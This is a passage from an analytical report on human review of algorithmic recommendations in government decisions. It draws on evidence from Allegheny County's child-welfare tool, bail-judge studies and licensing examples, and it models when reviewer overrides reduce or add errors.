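Researchers rarely get to study wrong recommendations in a working office, because planting them in real cases would be unethical. An accident let De-Arteaga and colleagues study them. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It used government records to estimate the risk that a child would later enter care or be the subject of another report, and showed staff a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal from the home was high enough, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

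The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had sometimes calculated its scores from incomplete records. The errors were usually small, but some were large enough to add or remove a mandatory flag. The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. They excluded cases in which staff had no choice, which left 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

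Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they had it, but they chose different kinds of reports. Among cases that qualified for a mandatory flag under the recalculated scores, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff also departed from the scores that were wrong. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have carried a mandatory flag at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, even when the fault had lowered it by more than 12 points.

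Some evidence besides their agreement with the recalculated score also suggests that staff chose well. Social workers who investigated cases in the same 11 to 15 range opened more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others.

In Allegheny County, the closest equivalent to a wrong rejection is a score that is too high, because it can lead to an unnecessary investigation of a family. The researchers did not find a similarly clear pattern of staff correcting these errors, except at the top of the scale. There, staff investigated 57% of the cases that the tool wrongly showed as mandatory, compared with 66% of all the cases it showed as mandatory. Some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed a visit anyway, since the score was only one consideration.

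This study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have calculated with complete data. A score that is correct in this sense can still be a poor forecast. The results therefore show that staff could compensate for missing data, but they are much weaker evidence about whether staff could recognise a flaw in the model itself.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the office helped. Staff had heard the phone call and could still open the county's records, which often contained the missing information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. Keller's reviewer would be in a similar position to the experienced staff if he had to read her documents anyway and had licensed pharmacies for years without a score.

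The study also found little sign of selective adherence. After the office began using the tool, staff investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about White children. Among cases that warranted a mandatory flag, the investigation rate rose for both groups and did not appear to depend on neighbourhood poverty. These are averages for the whole office, so individual workers may still have used the scores selectively.

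### What an override rate can show

From 2014, Poland's employment offices used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Officials could change a person's profile, but they reportedly changed very few. Critics blamed officials' lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have set out the rules for profiling in a statute, and the government abandoned the system in 2019.

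The critics may well have been right about the officials, but the low number of changes does not prove it. Suppose *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and *f* is the share of correct ones that they also override. Then:

override rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

An authority usually knows only the figure on the left. Very different combinations of the figures on the right can produce it. For example, these three invented offices each have 1,000 recommended rejections and ten overrides.

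| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones that reviewers override | Correct ones that reviewers override | Wrong rejections issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate system, careful reviewers** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Poor system, deferential reviewers** | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| **Poor system, random overrides** | 100 | 1 | 9 | 99 |

All three offices have an override rate of 1%. In the last one, the reviewers do no better than if they chose files at random, because they override 1% of the wrong recommendations and 1% of the correct ones. They also approve nine applicants who did not meet the standard. To tell these offices apart, someone has to find out which recommendations were wrong without relying on the reviewers' decisions.

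A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. Staff in Allegheny County overrode 34% of the mandatory flags they saw, which by itself could mean that they were alert, stubborn or short of investigators. But they overrode 43% of the flags that should not have been there, so they must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones. This means they could tell the two apart to some extent. The researchers could work this out only because they had a second set of scores.

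A file can show whether a licence was withdrawn, but it is much less clear what would make someone's employment profile wrong, which was an additional problem in Poland. If officials there had no agreed standard for the correct profile, they had little basis for an override, and nobody could easily have calculated how many errors they missed.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that European data-protection authorities and the British regulator have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An authority could fail this test because its system is accurate, or pass it because its reviewers override at random.

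### Green's case against oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposed laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches depend on people overseeing algorithms, which people do badly.

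An agency can easily avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having a person sign them. Officials with discretion can correct an algorithm, but research suggests that they often override it in the wrong cases. Requiring meaningful involvement seems stricter, but none of the policies defines it precisely. They suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, including some in which the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. He also cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

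He also argues that these policies can make things worse by legitimising poor systems. If an algorithm is too inaccurate or too crude to use alone, a government ought to improve it or stop using it. A rule that requires human review lets officials keep it and praise it as more objective than people, while telling critics that a person has the last word. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its jobseeker algorithm for its objectivity and precision while calling it only a "second opinion".

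His most striking example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a clearly incorrect facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators and said the software had not failed, though he also said it was wrong 96% of the time. Better investigators might have prevented that arrest, but the department still has to explain why it gives investigators matches it expects to be wrong so often.

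When the scores from Allegheny County's tool were wrong, staff provided much of the protection that the county had promised. The case is a good test of Green's argument because he uses the tool as an example. He quotes the county's assurance that the tool had few, if any, unintended harmful effects because staff were willing to use their own discretion, and he considers this the kind of false comfort that allows doubtful systems into government.

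Green acknowledges that result in half a sentence and contrasts it with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The result deserves more weight because it comes from trained staff making real decisions. It contradicts any claim that people cannot correct an algorithm's errors. It is consistent with Green's more cautious claim that they cannot do so *reliably*, because the staff still followed more than half of the mistaken flags.

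The county's experience also helps to answer one of his theoretical objections. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which seems almost impossible if both have the same information. But in Allegheny County, staff had heard a phone call that the algorithm had no access to, and could look at records it had failed to count. They could notice that a family's history was missing without being better forecasters. Keller's reviewer could likewise find the false entry by reading her letter or calling the regulator, but he could not check that way whether 34% was the right estimate for someone with her record.

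Green's demand for evidence before a government relies on human oversight is also justified. Allegheny County could not have known in advance that its staff would compensate for missing data, and it has a measurement of this only because the tool malfunctioned and the county disclosed the malfunction. Another office might copy the tool and the promise of human discretion but give its staff a summary instead of the original records.

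The staff corrected for the fault in individual cases, but apparently without realising that the calculations were wrong. A manager who looked only at the resulting decisions could easily have concluded that the tool was working. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the data behind each score on the screen might have helped staff notice the fault, or might have led them to trust the display and stop opening the original records.

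## When does human review make decisions worse?

A reviewer who can overturn recommendations may overturn a correct one. Staff in Allegheny County overrode mistaken flags more often than correct ones, but they overrode both. If most recommendations are correct, a reviewer has more chances to introduce a mistake than to fix one. Even a reviewer who is fairly good at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones can therefore leave the authority with more mistakes than the software would have made alone.

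### Repairing and spoiling decisions

Let *q* be the share of recommended rejections that are correct. As in the formula for the override rate, *c* and *f* are the shares of wrong and correct recommendations that reviewers overturn. If an authority issued every recommended rejection without review, a share 1 − *q* of them would be wrong. A reviewer removes a share (1 − *q*)*c* of errors by overturning wrong recommendations, and adds a share *qf* by approving applicants who do not meet the standard. Total errors fall only if:

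(1 − *q*)*c* > *qf*

Suppose software recommends 1,000 rejections, 95% of them correct, and reviewers overturn 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The reviewers prevent 20 of the 50 wrong rejections, leaving 30, but they also turn an average of 47.5 of the 950 correct rejections into wrong approvals. Total errors rise from 50 to 77.5 because there are 19 times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones, while the reviewers are only eight times as likely to overturn a wrong one.

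Review lowers the number of errors only if more than half of all overrides are right. In this example, 20 of the 67.5 overrides are right, or about 30%. A reviewer who picks files at random is as likely to overturn a correct recommendation as a wrong one, so he reduces errors only if most recommendations are wrong. In Michigan, about 85% of MiDAS's fully automated fraud findings were wrong, so deciding each one by coin toss would have reduced errors.

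The same reviewers can therefore improve decisions with one system and worsen them with another. If only 80% of the recommendations were correct, they would fix 80 errors and introduce 40. If 99% were correct, they would fix four and introduce about 50. If an authority buys more accurate software but doesn't change its review process, its reviewers may start to introduce more errors than they fix.

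### Weighing the two errors

So far, each error has counted the same. A wrong rejection may deserve more weight because the applicant has to get it corrected and may give up. The reviewers in the first example correct 20 wrong rejections but add 47.5 wrong approvals, so they reduce harm only if a wrong rejection counts more than 2.375 times as much as a wrong approval. Harm falls from 150 to 137.5 at a weight of three, but rises from 100 to 107.5 at a weight of two.

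The result is very sensitive to how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Correct recommendations that reviewers overturn | Wrong rejections | Wrong approvals | Total errors | Weight above which review reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **1%** | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 | 0.475 |
| **2%** | 30 | 19 | 49 | 0.95 |
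| **5%** | 30 | 47.5 | 77.5 | 2.375 |
| **10%** | 30 | 95 | 125 | 4.75 |

With equal weights, these reviewers break even when they overturn about 2.1% of the correct recommendations, or roughly one in 48.

Whoever sets a cutoff for rejection also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much a wrong rejection counts relative to a wrong approval. Ruth Keller's authority rejects applicants who have more than a 30% chance of a serious breach. Of every 100 applicants just above that line, about 70 would run their pharmacies without a serious breach. Rejecting them all makes sense only if 30 bad pharmacies do at least as much harm as the loss of 70 good ones. If a serious breach is the test of who should have a licence, a wrong rejection then counts at most 0.43 times as much as a wrong approval. Managers who defend the cutoff with that weight must also apply it to their reviewers, and reviewers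 who overturned only 1% of the correct recommendations would then do more harm than good.

### Sixty-two bail judges

The most detailed evidence on overrides in real cases comes from bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with an algorithm's estimate of whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

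A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

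On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, so the people they kept in jail were, if anything, slightly less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released.

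The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in their 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* paper, and add that the better judges' overrides also made decisions fairer. These judges did not override less often or have more experience. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to reliably identify the 10%, but a judge's record in the first half of the period helped predict her record in the second half.

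Licensing reviewers can differ in the same way without the average showing it. Suppose two reviewers each take half of the 1,000 files in the first example. One overturns 60% of the wrong recommendations and 1% of the correct ones, and the other overturns 20% and 9%. Together they produce the same 77.5 errors, but the first reviewer cuts the errors in her half from 25 to about 15, while the second raises them from 25 to about 63. Keeping both reviewers preserves the second one's mistakes, but dismissing both would also lose the first one's good work.

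### The same scores in Wisconsin and Utah

The judges in that city all had the algorithm's advice, so the study does not show whether they would have decided better or worse without it. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes it as the first field trial of its kind. The trial ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff numbered cases as they arrived, and the numbers determined, essentially at random, which cases came to the judge with a Public Safety Assessment. The assessment scores a defendant's risk from age and criminal history. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for either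 cash bail or release on a signature.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but their decisions were not measurably more accurate. If the court had always followed the tool, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it, the closest equivalent here to a wrong rejection. Judges who did not see the recommendation imposed cash bail in 25.2% of their cases, while the tool recommended it in 36.5% of those cases.

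Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how much an unnecessary cash bail would have to count, relative to a mistaken release, for the judges to be preferable to the tool. The judges were preferable if it counted at least 1.63 times as much for missed court dates, or at least 0.35 times as much for violent crime. They found no weight between 0.01 and 100 at which the tool was clearly better. They present these figures, which come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, as an illustration of their method rather than as final results.

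The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm the same release rate as each judge. The Dane County comparison used the tool's own cutoff, so a harsh cutoff counted against the tool even if it ranked defendants well. The county might have reduced the unnecessary cash bails by raising the cutoff, without using a reviewer.

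Newer results from four counties in Utah show how much the effect of advice depends on local practice. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same scores in a randomised trial with 9,855 cases, in which the judges were harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of the cases decided without its advice, judges set cash bail although the tool would have recommended release. When they saw the advice, that share fell to 46.1%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad it is to impose cash bail on someone who did not need it. The more weight the analysis gave to that harm, the more often the decisions made with advice were better than those made without it.

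### A hundred and six experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

People can make better decisions with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly, a program 85%, and doctors using the program 80%. The program helps the doctors a lot, but patients would do better still if the doctors always accepted its answer. An authority deciding whether to buy software should compare people's decisions with and without it, and one deciding whether to add a reviewer should compare the software's results with and without a reviewer.

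Combinations of people and AI often fell short in decision-making tasks and showed more promise in creative ones, according to MIT Sloan (2024). They were also more likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI, according to a separate MIT Sloan summary. This fits the condition, since weaker software leaves more mistakes for people to find. The experiments all predate the current generation of models. If the software has improved since then and people have not, a reviewer probably adds accuracy in fewer tasks now. A pharmacy regulator still can't predict how its own staff will do from an average over such varied tasks.

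### Which official opens the file?

Human decisions also depend on who makes them. The court in the mid-Atlantic city assigned judges by shift, so they saw broadly similar defendants. Their release rates still ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. Some of this variation reflects different views of how much risk is acceptable. But misconduct rates among released defendants also varied a good deal between judges who released the same share of people, which suggests that the judges differed in skill too.

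Asylum is the best-known example among the decisions considered here. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Research grants have a similar problem. In 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon had new reviewers evaluate 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, and concluded that funding depended to a significant extent on which reviewers a proposal happened to get.

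Software that applies the same model to every file removes this kind of luck, and a human reviewer brings some of it back. The better of the two invented reviewers has a 60% chance of overturning the wrong recommendation in Keller's file, while the other has a 20% chance. But consistency only helps if the decisions are good. Robodebt made the same mistake about the incomes of hundreds of thousands of people.

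### When overrides are scarce

The same official may also decide differently from one day to the next. If Keller's manager questions anyone who overrides more than three recommendations a week, a reviewer who has already overridden three by Tuesday may accept the recommendation in her case.

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official with a limited number of overrides. She should use one only if the gain exceeds what she can expect from saving it. Suppose she has two cases left and one override. The standard recommendation has an even chance of being wrong in the last case, and if it is wrong, correcting it will be worth ten points on average, so saving the override is worth five points. She should use it on the current case if the correction is worth six points, but not if it is worth four.

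Under these assumptions, how often a reviewer should override the algorithm depends only on how the gains are distributed, not on their overall size. She should be patient if a few errors are disastrous and most are trivial, but she has less reason to wait if all the errors are about equally serious.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. They had no algorithm to override, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict the usual placement and counted every placement that differed from its prediction as an override. When more households had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter if the tree predicted transitional housing.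 The odds fell by 19% for a typical increase in the number of households leaving. The odds of an override of either kind were also 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The analysis does not show whether any of these overrides helped the household.

A limit on overrides could still improve decisions if reviewers saved them for the clearest mistakes. In the first example, suppose managers allowed 20 overrides instead of the usual 67 or so. If 15 of the 20 were right, total errors would be 40, fewer than with unlimited review or no review. If reviewers used them on the first files they doubted, only about six would be right, and total errors would be 58. The limit would also be hard to justify to Keller, because a regulator doesn't run out of pharmacy licences the way a caseworker may run out of beds.

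Other pressures change how often people follow recommendations without necessarily improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because they made leniency less risky for the judge.

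### The outcomes nobody sees

It is hard to tell whether human review made decisions worse when nobody knows how rejected applicants would have turned out. Bail researchers have the same problem, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime on the street. Without assumptions about how the detained defendants would have behaved, the data from Angelova and colleagues would be consistent with anywhere from none to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

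They narrowed the range using the near-random assignment of judges. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show roughly how such defendants behave when released. The researchers extrapolated from these judges to the rest. In a more cautious version, they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

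A licensing authority will find this hard to copy. It probably has no reviewer who approves nearly everyone, and managers often give the difficult files to experienced staff, so their results are not comparable with those of other reviewers.

But the authority needs less information than the bail researchers did. If its reviewers see only recommended rejections, review changes the outcome only for applicants whose rejections they overturn. Those applicants receive licences, and the authority can observe what they do with them. If most of them turn out to have met the standard, review reduced the number of errors. The authority still won't know about the 30 wrongly rejected applicants whose rejections the reviewers upheld, so it can't tell how much more review could have achieved.

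Even this evidence can be misleading. A pharmacist can meet the legal standard and later make a serious mistake, or fail it and, by luck, never make one. If inspectors visit the overridden cases more often, they may find breaches that they would have missed in other cases. Where officials can reject applicants whom the software would approve, the outcomes for those they reject can't be observed either.

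### What officials know

Another reply is that officials have information the software lacks. Keller's reviewer has her letter about the retirement, but the model has only a false entry.

Angelova and colleagues found that information the algorithm lacked helped some judges and misled others. Better and weaker judges used the facts available to the algorithm in nearly the same way. The researchers modeled each group's decisions from those facts alone. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, while the better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests that the better judges had noticed something useful outside the algorithm's data.

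The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although both facts were weak predictors of risk. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors that were better predictors. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no clear change. In a survey, the weaker judges put much more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the better ones on mental health, substance abuse and money. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they could not observe the judges' thinking.

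A licensing reviewer can have both relevant and irrelevant information that the model lacks. The retirement letter is relevant because it contradicts the ground for rejecting Keller. If the reviewer spent the morning on the case of a pharmacist who sold stolen medicines, what he learned there is irrelevant to Keller's case. The reply is right that officials may know more than the model, but that improves decisions only if they use the relevant information.

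### From bail to licences

Bail is an unusually simple decision to study. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could measure accuracy by counting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is harder to use where officials may pursue several aims, as in sentencing or college admissions. Many permit and grant decisions also involve several aims. If the law lets a regulator consider whether a town has another pharmacy, an official who accepts a somewhat riskier owner in a town without one may be applying the law correctly, but a study that counted only breaches would record her decision as a mistake.

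The working conditions differ too. The bail judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They were more like the reviewer who spent 90 seconds on each file than one who reads the attachments and can call the old regulator. Their algorithm was also fairly hard to outperform, since the city had tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. A newly purchased permit checker may not have been tested and updated in this way, and if its recommendations are wrong more often, reviewers have more errors to correct.

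A licensing reviewer may face an easier question than the judges, because he can check a recorded fact before he has to predict anything. If he overturns a recommendation only after confirming that the fact behind it is false, he will seldom overturn a correct one, which is the most important part of the condition. Deciding whether a withdrawal that did happen shows poor conduct is more like the judges' task, and there is little reason to expect licensing officials to agree about it more than judges do.

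Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, not whether an intervention would help. Cash bail may prevent a crime, make no difference, or make one more likely. Rejecting a pharmacist keeps her from running that pharmacy badly, but the town's patients may be no safer if they then buy medicines from an unregulated website. The accuracy of the software or the reviewer doesn't measure whether a rejection makes patients safer.

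### Accuracy and legitimacy

Even if all these replies fail and reviewers do raise the number of errors from 50 to 77.5, Keller could still object to a rejection by software. People may elect a government that manages the economy worse than a panel of experts would, but few conclude that the panel should govern. Similarly, she may think that only someone who holds public authority and can answer for using it should be able to refuse her a licence. Aziz Huq, who would usually prefer a well-calibrated machine decision, would probably think the extra errors are a lot to accept for the sake of having such a person decide.

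Reviewers who see only recommended rejections can't increase the number of wrong rejections, because the software would have rejected all of those applicants anyway. In the example, they reduce it from 50 to 30. All the additional errors are wrong approvals, and they affect the patients of about 47 pharmacies that should not have opened. Those patients also have a claim on the regulator, which exists largely to protect them. With grants or capped visas, review can hurt applicants too, because overturning one applicant's rejection takes a place from another, who may have deserved it more.

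Deciding how many wrong approvals to accept for each wrong rejection avoided is therefore a political choice as well as a technical one. Imai and colleagues say that decision-makers should set these values to reflect their own ethics and other constraints. In a public authority, however, the legislature, or officials who answer to it, should choose them openly rather than leave them to the personal views of whoever configured the software or opened the file.

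Legitimacy is a reason to keep reviewers only if they actually make the decisions. If nobody opened the files of the 30 people still wrongly rejected in the example, no human decided their cases.

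## How can review of a recommended rejection be made to work?

An authority that wants reviewers to catch mistakes has to change what they see, when they see it, how long they have, and which of their decisions somebody else checks, because telling them to be more careful will not help Ruth Keller much.

| Arrangement | Error it targets | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge the file before seeing the recommendation** | Anchoring on the score or draft letter | A full reading of every file | Experiments with volunteers |
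| **Hide or flag uncertain outputs** | Too much trust in weak predictions | Different treatment for some groups | Mostly legal and theoretical |
| **Add a second reviewer** | Mistakes that one person misses | More staff time, perhaps more wrong approvals | Depends on how independent the reviewers are |
| **Insert known test cases** | Inattention when errors are rare | Time spent on invented files | Experiments on visual search |
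| **Audit agreements as well as overrides** | Wrong rejections that nobody contests | A careful second look at a sample | Follows from ordinary sampling |
| **Send appeals to someone new** | Reluctance to admit a mistake | Time to learn the case afresh | Mostly indirect |

### The file before the score

If the reviewer reads Keller's documents and records a provisional answer before the screen shows "reject", the 34% can't influence his first reading. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before taking a computer's advice. Volunteers who were made to think first followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

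The volunteers were choosing ingredients for meals, so the effect may differ in size for licence decisions. The arrangement works only if the reviewer starts from the original documents, because the electronic form already contains the false entry. It also uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save. The software becomes a check on the reviewer, who may be too attached to his own answer to accept a good correction.

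### Uncertain outputs

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of handling predictions that the model itself rates as uncertain. The software can hide such a prediction, so that the official decides alone, or show it with a yellow warning flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives an outcome the probability *p*, then:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

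*H* is zero when the model is certain and highest, at 1, when the probability is 50%. Keller's 34% gives an entropy of 0.92. If the authority flagged everything from 0.9 upwards, it would flag her recommendation but not the one for an applicant at 31%, whose entropy is 0.89. That applicant is closer to the 30% cutoff, so a small error in her score is more likely to change the result. Entropy suits a system that switches its answer at 50%, as theirs does, but Keller's authority would do better to flag scores near its own cutoff.

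A flag would not reliably reveal a false entry either. If the misread phrase had pushed Keller's score to 95%, the model would have been wrong with high confidence, and the reviewer would have seen no warning.

Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in a model's training data. Hiding uncertain predictions would therefore send more people from those groups into a separate and often slower process. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues consider flagging uncertain predictions easier to defend, because everyone goes through the same process and the official loses no information.

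Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether flagging uncertain predictions improves decisions, and their case studies are hypothetical. They worry most that an official will see that a prediction in someone's favour is uncertain and override it to refuse them. That can't happen where reviewers see only recommended rejections. But a flag may also have no effect. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court required five written warnings with every report from a risk-scoring tool used in sentencing. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, since judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and have already seen the score.

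### A second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer can reduce errors or increase them, depending on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. In the earlier example, software recommended 1,000 rejections, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer overturned 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. Suppose the second reviewer has the same error rates and judges every file independently.

| | Wrong rejections | Wrong approvals | Total errors |
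|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **One reviewer** | 30 | 47.5 | 77.5 |
| **Two, and either can overturn** | 18 | 92.6 | 110.6 |
| **Two, and both must agree to overturn** | 42 | 2.4 | 44.4 |

Letting either reviewer overturn a recommendation protects applicants best, but it nearly doubles the number of wrong approvals. Requiring both reviewers to agree gives the fewest errors overall, but it helps wrongly rejected applicants very little.

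The figures also depend on the two reviewers making unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the electronic form, both will probably miss the false entry about Keller, and the authority will have paid for a second review that didn't catch the error. The second reviewer should start from the original documents, without seeing her colleague's conclusion. She is most useful where the file is accurate but officials could reasonably disagree, such as over whether a manager shares the blame for a withdrawn licence.

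### Test cases and audits

People become worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for a target in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports respond by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Reading a file is a different task, but reviewers who seldom see wrong recommendations may miss them for the same reason.

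A licensing authority could test its review staff by adding invented files with planted mistakes to their queue, such as a surrendered licence recorded as withdrawn. Staff should know that the queue contains test files, but not which ones. Some test files should have correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by overturning everything. If staff catch 80 of 100 planted mistakes, their true catch rate for that kind of mistake is probably between about 71% and 87%. The authority may learn little from this test about mistakes it did not think to plant.

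An audit of real decisions can find wrong rejections that reviewers confirmed. The authority has to take a random sample of confirmed rejections and have an experienced official decide each case again from the documents. Many organisations examine overrides because they look like exceptions, but overrides don't include these errors. If the official finds 12 wrong rejections in a sample of 300, about 4% of all confirmed rejections are wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 7%. At half an hour per file, reviewing the sample takes 150 hours. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation similarly advises regulators to check periodically how reviewers engage with AI, as well as how the software performs.

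### Who has to explain?

Requiring reviewers to justify only their overrides encourages them to agree with the algorithm, especially when time is short. If a reviewer has three minutes per file and needs five more to write up an override, each override uses the time for one or two other files.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool has raised this concern. It applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends enforcement actions, such as preparing someone's removal from the country. The Home Office says it does not use IPIC for applications to enter or remain in Britain, so the tool does not recommend rejections. But officials who use it face a similar choice between accepting a recommendation and departing from it.

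Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) draw on training materials that the campaign group and others obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Officials give no explanation when they accept a recommendation, but must choose a reason from a menu when they reject one. The menu includes "reason not listed", and a written explanation is optional. Rejecting a recommendation also requires them to update other databases so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again.

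In several versions of the tool, officials have five days to change a decision to accept a recommendation and 20 to change a decision to reject one. Privacy International argues that such "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and has asked Britain's data-protection regulator to investigate. According to the training materials, the Home Office collects officials' reasons for rejecting recommendations to find problems in its rules and data, which is sensible. It also told the regulator that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject. The materials show that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting one, but not how many wrong recommendations officials accept as a result.

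An authority could remove the imbalance without losing the information by asking for the same three things whichever way the reviewer decides: the fact that matters, the document that proves it, and the rule that applies. The authority needs these anyway to give reasons for a rejection. Making agreement harder than an override would go too far, because a reviewer in a hurry might then license an unfit pharmacist to avoid the paperwork.

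### What is known about Avola

Caseworkers in a Dutch city use a program called Avola to apply the legal rules on welfare benefits. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues examined Avola with eight people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil-society groups (*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, 2026).

Some of the concerns rest on documents and interviews. The caseworker has the final say on each application. The city's assessment of the program's effects on fundamental rights did not track error rates and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case.

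The concern about quality checks is hypothetical. A legal adviser from a civil-society group suggested that caseworkers were *perhaps* under time pressure not to disagree with Avola and had to justify any deviation to quality-assurance staff. The adviser was arguing that the city's public register of algorithms could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. None of the eight participants was a caseworker, and de Troya and colleagues do not document such a check. They also describe a hypothetical case in which an out-of-date record leads a trusting caseworker to refuse someone who qualifies.

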